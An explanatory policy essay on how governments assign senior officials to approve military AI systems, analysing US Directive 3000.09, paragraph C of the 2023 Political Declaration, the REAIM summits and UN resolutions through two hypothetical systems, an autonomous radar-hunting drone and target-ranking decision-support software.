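# Senior Official Oversight of Military AI and Why Governments Disagree About It

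## What senior officials can be asked to approve

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to steer drones, sort surveillance pictures, plan repairs and suggest what to bomb. Most of these uses never need a minister's attention. Many governments accept that a senior official should be answerable for the few whose failure would do the most harm. This would be a minister, a top civil servant or a top military officer with authority over much of a defence organisation. In the US-led Political Declaration of November 2023, states agreed that senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of military AI with "high-consequence applications".

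Governments disagree about what senior officials should approve, and no agreed text defines which rank counts as senior. Some governments want named officials to approve a weapon before anyone builds it. Others would set limits and leave the choices to commanders. Still others hold that approval at headquarters cannot replace a person's judgement about a particular attack. Governments also differ on who, if anyone, should check the official. They disagree partly because "approve" can refer to several decisions, which different people make years apart and with very different knowledge.

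### Weapons that select targets and software that suggests them

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can call it off. Traditional software can meet this definition, as Gregory Allen points out in a 2022 commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. His example is the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone that circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares the emissions it detects with a stored library of enemy radars, and attacks the source of a match.

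Example A is a drone of this kind. A commander sends it to search an area for vehicles carrying air-defence radar, and it attacks any it finds without further approval. People choose the area, the hours and the type of target, but nobody chooses the particular vehicle or looks at what is parked beside it.

A decision-support system, by contrast, analyses data or recommends actions to a person who then decides. Example B is software that draws on surveillance from many sources, ranks possible targets and passes the list to an officer, who approves or rejects each one before any weapon fires. The officer formally makes every decision, but the ranking determines which targets the officer looks at and in what order, and the officer may never look at a target low on the list. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko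 and colleagues, 2025) argues that advisory systems can shape lethal decisions without carrying any out, and so may escape rules that apply only to "autonomous" weapons.

*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes an American project already involving software like B. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relies on internal documents seen by Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more AI in designating targets.

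Some weapons are hard to classify because they fall between A and a weapon that a person aims. The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, describes a case where this distinction is hard to apply. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one.

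If the tanks move after the drones are launched, software has to work out which tanks in the area belonged to the original formation. Where it cannot tell, the swarm is in effect attacking a type of vehicle, which is what an autonomous weapon does under the Department's own definition. This can happen even though the drones and the order have not changed since launch.

The same equipment can also fall on either side of the line, depending on how people choose to use it. The American company Anduril makes the Altius, a drone that can run a whole mission unaided. According to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. An official who approves such a drone therefore also has to approve how it will be used, because a change of procedure could turn it into something close to example A.

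The American definitions may change, because in June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. In late September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the existing procedure as in force.

### Five decisions between the first design and the attack

In 2018 a group of government experts at the UN talks on autonomous weapons divided a weapon's life into phases, from early study through research, acquisition, deployment and use to the assessment afterwards. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020), working with the International Committee of the Red Cross, used these phases to examine when people need to exercise control. An official can approve or refuse at five main points within these phases.

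The decision to start development usually belongs to the heads of policy, research or procurement in a defence ministry. They have a design, an intended use and a plan for testing, but no evidence of how the finished system behaves. Little is lost if they refuse at this stage. With A, they can ask why the drone needs to attack without approval, and what it does if it strays outside its area. However, some work takes place before this decision. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the autonomous weapons policy, explained that the American procedure does not cover laboratory work, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported, and it also excludes early prototypes and field experiments. Officials may never face this decision with B if it develops through updates to a system that the military bought for sorting pictures.

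Fielding means putting the finished system into service. Officials of about the same rank decide whether to field it, often with the military chiefs whose forces will use it. By this stage they can see test results, training plans and a completed legal review, but only secondhand. In the American procedure, a working group assembles what Horowitz, in Breaking Defense, called "the paper package". Tests cover only the conditions that the testers thought of. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained on forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

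Once a system is in service, officials set rules for its use, including rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may use force, and more detailed targeting directives. Top commanders usually write these rules, though ministers tend to reserve the politically sensitive ones for themselves. These officials know the theatre, the enemy and roughly where civilians live. They don't know the individual target, but they can still set useful limits. They can keep A out of places with civilian traffic and shorten its search, since, as SIPRI notes, a weapon that roams further and longer is generally harder to predict. For B, they can require a second source of evidence for every target or limit how many recommendations one officer handles in an hour.

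A theatre commander, or sometimes a head of government, may then approve a campaign or a category of target, such as every mobile air-defence radar in one province for two weeks. They know the campaign's purpose and have estimates of the risk to civilians, but cannot know who will be near a particular radar on any given day. With A, this approval is close to the last decision about what to hit, because the launch order adds little beyond a time and a search area. With B, the approval sets what the software looks for, and someone else decides on each item it lists.

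The commander in charge of a single attack, or an officer on duty, normally decides whether to approve it. Only at this point can a person use current information to weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians, as the law of armed conflict requires. *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (Sanders, 2024) stresses that the value of a strike changes with the time, the place and the state of the battle. Modern communications have brought high command closer to the battlefield, and a minister could also make this decision, but only for a handful of strikes. B allows this judgement every time, provided that the officer has time to make it, but A does not allow it after launch. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), witnesses told Congress in September 2026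 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time available to intervene.

A senior official's single approval can shape thousands of attacks, and the official knows almost nothing about any of them. Australia has made the fullest case that early decisions can make up for the lack of a later one. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, it told other governments in 2019 that it embeds controls at every stage of design, development, training and use. Sanders, a former Australian Army legal officer, explains this "system of control" with a rifle. A government directs the purchase, testers check that the rifle performs, lawyers check that it can meet legal standards, instructors train the soldier and commanders restrict when the soldier may fire. The Australian system has nine stages, from setting national priorities to evaluation after the action.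 On this reasoning, a weapon could lawfully strike with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it, if the earlier controls were good enough.

SIPRI takes the opposite view on the crucial step, arguing that human involvement at earlier stages cannot substitute for measures at the point of use that let people judge the specific attack. The two positions are closer than they look, because Sanders allows that one of the early controls might be a bar on strikes where nobody can properly assess the circumstances in advance. Planners can settle most of what matters about A's targets beforehand inside a well-enforced exclusion zone at sea, but not in a town. The remaining dispute is whether international rules should require control during every attack or let that requirement depend on such circumstances. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of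 the UN talks put almost exactly this question to governments in 2025. The principles that states had already affirmed, reproduced by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2022), do not settle it. They keep responsibility with humans and allow human-machine interaction "at various stages of the life cycle".

### Oversight, control and legal review

Even people inside the military confuse senior oversight with an operator's control of a weapon. In 2021 a US Army colonel who worked on requirements for counter-drone weapons said that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision to fire. "He is simply wrong," Allen wrote in the CSIS commentary. The policy required a senior review of certain weapons but did not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon can therefore pass that review and then select its own targets, while one whose operator picks every target may never need a senior official's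 approval.

Operator control is largely a matter of design, training and staffing. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, two researchers whom SIPRI cites, calculate the number of people needed to run unmanned vehicles safely as

Nh = Nv + Np + 1

where Nv is the number of vehicles, Np the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person a safety officer. One drone with one payload therefore needs three people. A senior official can insist on that crew before fielding, but cannot stay alert on its behalf or cure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

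Legal review is narrower and covers only whether forces could use a weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states party to the protocol to conduct such reviews, and the United States has conducted its own as a matter of policy since 1974, according to Wood and Hamilton. The 2023 declaration deals with legal reviews and senior officials in separate paragraphs. A lawful weapon may still be a bad idea because it fails too often, endangers friendly troops or could start a fight that nobody wanted, and the senior official's job is to weigh those risks. The two roles overlap because, as Sanders observes, somebody has to decide what level of performance counts as legal compliance for a given weapon in a given setting, which is partly a policy choice. Testing is a separate process that establishes what the system can do. All of these reviews draw on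 the same evidence, as Wood and Hamilton note, so weak tests mislead both the lawyer and the senior official.

Parliaments and courts are outside the defence organisation. They can pass laws, withhold money, question ministers or judge an attack afterwards, but they seldom approve a particular system. The September hearing was oversight of this kind. Another example is the provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual US defence bill, reported in June in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The minister who approved A is one of the people a parliament has to check.

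### Approving a system and supervising it afterwards

A system keeps changing after an official approves it. Wood and Hamilton explain why this is a particular problem for machine learning, in which developers build AI by training a model on data. Models in service perform better after retraining on fresh data from the theatre, so commanders have good reason to want updates. But the necessary testing can take longer than the supplier needs to produce the next version, and even a small change in the data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace.

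Allen warned in the CSIS commentary that sending every retrained model back to senior officials would make an already demanding procedure unworkable. Allen proposed that officials instead approve the process: how developers produce new training data, how they test an update, and which new features would trigger another full review. The 2023 American directive requires a new senior review when the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved, and it requires a monitoring regime before fielding. Someone at a lower level still has to judge whether a difference is substantial. Wood and Hamilton propose conducting reviews alongside development, with legal and operational advisers working inside the companies.

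With A, suppose the enemy introduces a new radar and engineers add its signature to the drone's library. If that signature resembles a civilian airport radar's, the update is more than the routine maintenance it appears to be, and a senior official who relies on the original approval will not learn of it. Changes to B are even harder to notice, because retraining can reorder the list without altering anything on the officer's screen. To supervise B, a senior official would need regular figures on how often officers reject its recommendations and how many approved targets later proved to be mistakes, along with the authority to suspend the software if those figures got worse.

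## What the 2023 declaration and later shared texts say

The main international commitment on senior officials is one sentence in the 2023 declaration, which has two versions. The US State Department published the first on 16 February 2023, during a summit in The Hague. It hoped other governments would endorse the text, according to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*. Eight months later, no endorsers had been announced, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law. The second version followed in November, after negotiations with other governments, and more than 40 countries had joined it by the middle of the month.

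### From the February text to the November text

Under the February version, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced almost word for word, senior officials were to oversee how states develop and deploy "all military AI capabilities with high-consequence applications", including "weapon systems". Paragraph C of the November *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* drops "all", says senior officials should "effectively and appropriately oversee" these capabilities, and changes the final "weapon systems" to "such weapon systems".

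Other measures changed at the same time, and several of them bear on who controls a weapon.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officials | Oversee "all" high-consequence military AI | "Effectively and appropriately" oversee high-consequence military AI |
| Nuclear weapons | People keep control of the steps critical to a decision on their use | No measure |
| Care by personnel | Appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care |
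| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce the risk |
| Records of how developers built a system | Auditable | Transparent to the state's own defence personnel, who can audit them |
| Exports | Endorsers discuss how to apply the practices to AI they sell abroad | No mention |

*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) is a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on the November text, published by two Pentagon officials within days of its release. Shawn Steene, an adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the declaration, while Chris Jenks, a law of war adviser to the US Army, did not. They do not explain why "all" disappeared or where the two adverbs came from. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) attributes most of the changes to haggling over individual words, but its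 examples come from other paragraphs.

The November wording drops "all", which makes it easier for a government to argue for leaving out one awkward system, although a plural with no qualifier can still mean every system. It also adds "effectively", which strengthens the sentence. A minister who signed every request without examining it could claim oversight under the February wording, but that claim is harder to make under the November wording.

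According to Depp, who was an analyst at the Center for a New American Security and outside the negotiations, the nuclear measure was dropped because many signatories felt that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, gives the same reason but cites Depp for it, so the explanation rests on one account. Governments continued to address the subject. More than 60 countries endorsed a text with language on human involvement in nuclear decisions at a summit in Seoul in 2024, as Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports. In October 2025 Mexico introduced a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but no nuclear-armed state supported it.

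Depp thinks the omission makes little difference to American policy, because Washington had already made the same promise in its 2022 nuclear policy and in a joint statement with Britain and France. It matters more for endorsers' promises to each other. Software that helps to detect a missile launch would count as high-consequence on almost any reading of paragraph C, so senior officials should still oversee its development. But endorsers do not promise in the November text that a person will control the decision to use a nuclear weapon.

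### Paragraph C, phrase by phrase

Governments can endorse paragraph C in good faith and still run very different systems, because each phrase in it has at least two sensible readings.

"Senior officials" could mean the minister, the minister's deputy and the chief of defence, who answer for the whole organisation and can refuse something that one of the services badly wants. It could also mean the general in charge of one service's purchasing, who has less independence but more time to read the test reports. A country with a strict tradition of civilian control might exclude military officers. The U.S. State Department (2023) named Germany, Malawi and San Marino among the endorsers, and a single job title would probably not suit all three.

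The adverbs leave as much room for interpretation. A government could call its oversight effective because the procedure works as written and every file reaches the right official on time. A stricter government would ask whether its officials had enough independent information to refuse a system, and whether they ever refused one. "Appropriately" can justify more scrutiny or less. Steene and Jenks do not define it here, but in their comments on testing and safeguards they take "appropriate" to mean in proportion to the harm a failure would cause. On that reading, example A, the drone that picks its own targets, deserves far closer scrutiny than software that plans repairs. Another government could take the word to mean suited to its own institutions and staff, and scrutinize its systems less.

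"Oversee" probably allows the widest range of interpretations. In the strongest sense, officials approve or refuse each system before work continues. In a weaker sense, they receive regular reports and can step in, and in an even weaker one, they set a policy and leave others to apply it. American summaries tend to use the strong sense. For example, a Defense Department news item on the Joint Base San Antonio website describes the commitment as "senior-level review".

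Steene and Jenks rule out only the weakest reading of paragraph C, that a minister satisfies it simply by being in charge of the armed forces. In their view, officials must oversee these AI capabilities in particular, not just the defence establishment in general. As an example of what the paragraph calls for, they cite the American senior review, in which top officials approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Because the review is only an example, other states can comply by other means, but Steene and Jenks do not describe any. Their commentary also does not bind the other endorsers, who may read the paragraph differently.

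The commentary is much firmer about "development and deployment", explaining that paragraph C does not cover use. Other paragraphs address use through legal reviews and similar steps, appropriate care by the personnel involved, and training for the people who use a system or approve its use. So once example A is in service, no senior official has to approve the area it searches or the type of target it attacks. With example B, the software that ranks targets for an officer, a senior official does not have to decide how many recommendations the officer may handle in an hour.

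A government could still read more into the phrase than Steene and Jenks do. Armed forces also "deploy" a system when they send it to a theatre of war, so a minister might have to approve sending A to a particular conflict as well as putting it into service. "Development" can also cover different periods. It can begin with a laboratory prototype or a formal programme, and end at delivery or continue for as long as engineers retrain the model.

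The phrase "high-consequence applications" has the most practical effect because it determines which systems reach a senior official. The declaration doesn't define the phrase, list the applications it covers or set a threshold. Some filter is needed because, as Steene and Jenks stress, "military AI capabilities" includes payroll, recruitment and promotion as well as weapons, intelligence and decision support.

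One government might judge a system by how much harm a single failure could do. A would meet this test, but B may not, because each bad recommendation affects one strike and an officer stands between the recommendation and the strike. Another government might add up the harm over every occasion on which its forces use the system, which would rank B near the top. A third might include any system whose malfunction could start or widen a war, even if no weapon is attached to it. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, warns that adversaries could easily misinterpret such failures and escalate in response.

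In the phrase "such weapon systems", the word "such" has no obvious referent, because no weapon appears earlier in the sentence. It may mean weapons with high-consequence applications, in which case a government first has to decide whether a given weapon is one of them. Or it may mean all weapons that contain AI. A guided missile that uses AI to stay locked on a target the pilot has chosen would need senior official oversight under the second reading, but probably not under the first. The February text said "weapon systems" without "such", which better supported the broader reading.

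Suppose two endorsing states both buy B. In one, the defence minister and the chief of defence study the test results and refuse to field the software until its makers explain the ranking. In the other, a general responsible for software decides that a tool that only gives advice is not high-consequence, and mentions it in a yearly report. Both governments can cite paragraph C in their defence, and nobody has the authority to rule that either is wrong.

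### Agreeing on a sentence without agreeing on its application

Diplomats speak of constructive ambiguity when negotiators choose words that each side can read in its own way. UN Security Council Resolution 242, adopted after the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, is a standard example. Its English text refers to Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied", without "the" before "territories", and governments have argued ever since over whether that means all of them. The term implies that the ambiguity is intended, but Steene and Jenks give no sign that the drafters of paragraph C intended it.

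The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a description that doesn't require this assumption. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) discusses people who firmly agree on a general principle but sharply disagree about particular cases, though it is mostly about people who agree on a result but not on the reasons for it. Sunstein calls the first kind of agreement incompletely specified, and Paragraph C fits this description well. Austria wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and the United States has opposed one, yet both endorsed oversight by senior officials. They could do so because neither had to say which systems the officials should stop.

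Vague wording does less damage where an institution can interpret it. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal compare international agreements by how far they bind states, how precise they are, and how far states delegate interpretation and enforcement to third parties. They call an agreement soft law if it is weak in at least one of these respects. A court can work out the meaning of a vague treaty case by case, and a voluntary standard can be precise enough for anyone to check who follows it. The 2023 declaration is weak in all three respects, since it is not binding, paragraph C is imprecise, and its endorsers did not appoint anyone to interpret it.

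The strongest practical argument for accepting the looser wording is the number of endorsers. According to Palayer and Bruun, the February text attracted no public signatures, and the United States revised it to broaden support. The November version had 58 signatures by the end of 2024. The looser wording does not fully explain the increase, since American diplomats were also campaigning for signatures and the nuclear measure had been removed. Still, if the text had fixed ranks and thresholds, many governments would have had to either reorganise their ministries before signing or not sign at all.

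Open wording also leaves room to learn. Abbott and Snidal argue that soft law suits problems that states do not yet understand, because they can try an arrangement and adjust it later. American officials made a similar argument in Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, emphasised that the process did not mean imposing American standards on countries with very different institutions and levels of technology, and said others could learn from Ukraine's experience of using AI in combat. The American Society of International Law's note says that a non-binding approach gives militaries flexibility. It also implies that existing international law is adequate, which many governments dispute.

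Kahn, then at Georgetown University, defends the declaration as a confidence-building measure, a way for states to share information to lower the risk of an unintended war. Cold War examples include the Washington–Moscow hotline, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the duty to announce large troop movements in advance. Kahn argues that these measures worked because they accumulated, each dealing with one narrow source of misunderstanding, and that the declaration could be an early piece of a similar set. But the declaration is harder to verify than a duty to announce troop movements, because other states cannot see whether a minister read the test report on a drone. Kahn partly accepts this, and lists a way of measuring progress among the things the declaration still needs.

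The main criticism of the declaration is that it includes no test of compliance. Endorsers agree to make their commitment public and to "release appropriate information" about how they carry it out, but each decides what is appropriate. The declaration does not provide for outside inspection either. Steene and Jenks explain that the paragraph on auditing concerns a state's own defence personnel and does not require a state to let outsiders audit anything. Depp adds that an agreement among governments that already agree does little to change behaviour and only writes down an existing norm. Campaigners for a treaty were harsher. The American Society of International Law's note quotes an official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on some autonomous weapons, who called the February text "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

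The critics have the stronger argument on compliance. Nobody knows how many of the 58 endorsers changed anything because of paragraph C, and the promise to release "appropriate" information was never likely to reveal this. But their objection applies less to governments that had no policy on military AI when they signed. For those governments, even an open-ended sentence could prompt somebody to ask which official was responsible, provided the endorsers kept meeting and comparing answers.

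### What the endorsers did next

The endorsing countries met once as a full group, at a plenary the State Department held near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. More countries had joined over the winter, bringing the total to 54. The meeting drew 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Breaking Defense counted 46 endorsing governments and 14 observers.

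China has never endorsed the declaration, although some secondary accounts list it as an endorser. In November 2023, Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post described China as "notably absent". The mistake may come from the summit in The Hague that February, where China joined a separate and much looser Call to Action.

At the plenary, the endorsers set up three working groups and divided most of the declaration's ten measures among them. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered testing, defined uses and safeguards against failure. Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which covered training, documentation and the care personnel should take. Austria led the group on oversight, at first without a partner. This group covered legal reviews, unintended bias and paragraph C, so it was the obvious place to work out what senior officials should do.

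There is little public evidence of what it achieved. In a submission to the UN, written before May 2025, Austria described itself as co-chair with Germany and said the two had been "facilitating the sharing of best practices" in dealing with challenges and forming policy. The submission mentioned no guideline, definition or report. The endorsers also presented their work at a UN side event in October 2024, recorded in UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The organisers promised to show how states were "putting principles into action", again through expert exchanges, shared practices and help for countries with less expertise. Officials may well have learned from one another in these meetings. Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, told Breaking Defense that the process was valuable partly because governments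 could talk behind closed doors. Because the talks were private, outsiders have no agreed account of what senior oversight should involve.

The full group was due to meet again in 2025. According to Just Security, the process stopped when the American administration changed that year. The declaration has no expiry date and endorsers can keep applying it at home, but the United States had called the meetings, led one of the groups and supplied much of the material. The March 2024 agenda drew heavily on Pentagon methods, including an online toolkit for officials who manage AI projects. By February 2026, endorsers had lost their most promising way to agree on what paragraph C means.

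### From Seoul to the United Nations

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) bring governments together with companies, academics and campaigners. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, where 57 governments joined the Call to Action, which invited states to develop national policies on military AI. The American declaration first appeared at the same summit, but the two texts are separate and have different supporters.

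South Korea held the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, with the Netherlands, Kenya, Singapore and Britain as co-hosts. It produced a Blueprint for Action, a non-binding list of 20 points. Palayer and Bruun count 63 countries that adopted it, while The Japan Times reported 60 out of 96 participants at the time. The United States was among the countries that adopted the blueprint. China, India and Israel attended but did not adopt it, and the hosts had not invited Russia.

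Governments at Seoul went further than paragraph C in one respect, by saying that policy should address decision-support systems for combat, along with AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. A state that endorsed the Blueprint therefore can't easily treat B as office software. The governments also agreed on human responsibility, "appropriate human involvement" and the ability to understand and trace a system's outputs. None of the principles that Palayer and Bruun describe assigns a decision to an official of any particular rank. Just Security judged that the Blueprint raised awareness but gave little detail on how to carry out its actions.

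The Netherlands and South Korea then took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI, encouraged states to share good practices and asked the Secretary-General to collect their views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons.

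Only 31 member states submitted views, compared with 73 for a similar report on autonomous weapons the year before. In SIPRI's chapter for the following year, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) take this as a sign that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject. The states that replied identified 11 priorities for further talks, including AI that directly supports combat, national regulation and measures to build transparency. The priorities did not include the question of which officials should approve what. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended a dedicated UN process open to all states.

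In December 2025 the Assembly took a modest step towards one with Resolution 80/58, which provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the first resolution, voted against this one, as did Israel, Russia, North Korea and Burundi. At the end of July, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) wrote in *AI in the Military Domain* that the recent UN discussions had added a new forum on military AI. The resolutions have given almost every government a place to discuss the subject, but voting for further talks commits a defence ministry to very little.

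### A more detailed text with fewer signatures

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its organisers wanted the final document to deal with implementation, which the Blueprint had largely left out. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn. The United States and China did not sign. ThePrint, which carried the same report, listed Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine among the main signatories.

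The number of signatories fell from about 60 to 35 while several pressures were present at once, so the fall does not show how much any one of them mattered. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* argues that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington, and to a lesser extent with Beijing, find it hard to sign principles that the great powers might oppose. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, saw a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants responsible limits but fears being the only one to observe them.

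The REAIM *Pathways to Action* contains neither "senior officials" nor "high-consequence". Its closest provision to paragraph C encourages each state to designate a national focal point within the relevant departments, "for example, a Chief Responsible AI Officer or equivalent". A government that follows this suggestion has a particular person whom other departments, foreign governments and perhaps a parliament can approach, whereas paragraph C allows responsibility to be spread across a ministry.

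The officer's tasks, however, are to help coordinate the government's work, put responsible practices into effect and support international cooperation. They do not include approving or refusing a system. A state would follow the text whether it appointed a deputy minister with power to halt a programme or a middle-ranking official who organises workshops. A coordinator might even weaken senior oversight if ministers came to regard AI as that person's responsibility.

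The *Pathways* are more specific about the stage that paragraph C leaves out. States should consider assessing risks before they use a system as well as before they deploy it, and should update the assessment as the system, its surroundings and the threats change. They should make clear who is individually responsible in the chain of command, both for operations and for relevant functions over a system's life. For B, software should "support, not replace" human judgement, and a state deciding how much human involvement is appropriate should take account of training and fatigue. These points give an official better questions to ask before fielding B, such as how many hours an officer spends approving targets, but no figure to apply. For A, the text recommends tying each system to the uses for which the military has tested it, but does not specify who may authorise a new use.

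The *Pathways* use firm verbs for some duties, such as upholding international law, conducting legal reviews and keeping audit trails. The wording is milder on the points closest to senior oversight, where states need only "encourage" clear chains of command and the choice of a focal point, and "consider" risk assessments. The *Pathways* also invite states and others to act on the whole list "as applicable". A government could sign, consider these points carefully and keep its existing procedure for approving systems.

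The most useful addition in the *Pathways* may be a voluntary confidence-building measure, one of several, under which states can share information on their "governance structures and oversight arrangements" where this is consistent with national security. If the signatories published which rank approves which kind of system, and at what stage, outsiders could at last compare what governments mean by oversight without learning anything about a particular weapon. The *Pathways* set no deadline or format for such reports, and no institution is responsible for collecting them.

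## Review by named officials before a weapon is built and fielded

The United States already publishes which officials must approve which kinds of weapon, and when. The Pentagon first issued these rules, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and rewrote them in January 2023. Three top officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The directive does not ban any weapon. Allen explained in the CSIS commentary that an organisation that wants to build an autonomous weapon must either pass an "incredibly rigorous" senior review or qualify for an exemption.

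### Why put the decision so high

A military service that has spent years on a new drone has an incentive to believe it is ready, and others may bear the damage from a mistake. In a letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, the Arizona senator Gallego (2026) warned that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians or friendly troops in an allied country, that country might restrict American bases or overflights. An adversary could tamper with a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident. The managers of a drone programme are not responsible for American access to foreign bases, but the under secretary of defense for policy has to consider it, and can refuse a weapon that its own service considers finished.

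Required review by named officials suits decisions that are rare, serious and hard to reverse once troops have thousands of the weapons. If few systems need this review, the officials can give each one proper attention. One official is responsible for policy, another for technology or purchasing, and the third for the armed forces, so they assess each weapon from different positions. Any of them can stop a weapon, because all three must approve it. After a disaster, investigators know whose approvals to look for.

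The review also decides how much risk of unintended attacks is acceptable for each weapon. The directive requires designers to minimise failures, which the glossary of the 2023 version defines as reducing that risk to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but it sets no figure. A service that wants the weapon is poorly placed to make this judgement alone.

Outsiders can see which offices approve weapons but not which weapons they have approved. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons after the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). They were still saying little nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported.

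### Who approves, and on what evidence

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, must approve a weapon both before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying and maintaining equipment, must also approve it before fielding.

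The largest programmes enter formal development at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering a complete system. Others enter it after a preliminary design review. Fielding covers any weapon that forces put into operational use, including a prototype, so a service needs the second approval even for a drone it describes as experimental if troops are fighting with it.

At the first stage the officials judge a design and a set of plans. With example A, the drone that searches an area for radar vehicles and attacks them without further approval, they would have to verify seven things:

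- The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.
- The drone will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator.
- The way it selects targets, together with the plan for using it, takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets.
- Its safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity keep failures and their consequences to a minimum.
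- The developers have a plan for realistic tests, including tests of what an enemy might do to it.
- They also have a plan for following the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.
- Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

The third item is the hardest for A, because nobody checks what is parked beside the radar before the drone strikes. The drone's designers could address this with a better sensor, a smaller warhead or a rule against using it near towns. The officials can weigh all three options, because the directive requires them to consider the drone's design and planned use together.

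By the second stage, the developers must have results from testing the weapon under realistic conditions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions off. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found in service. Training and tactics must already exist, and lawyers must have finished their review.

The directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no fixed meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 American government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. People can exercise this judgement in advance, when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and need not control it by hand. This flexibility lets one policy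 cover both a ship's missile defences and a drone over a city, but it also means that two sets of officials could reach opposite decisions about the same weapon and both be following the directive.

In June 2026 a defense official made much the same mistake as the Army colonel whom Allen had corrected. The official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities.

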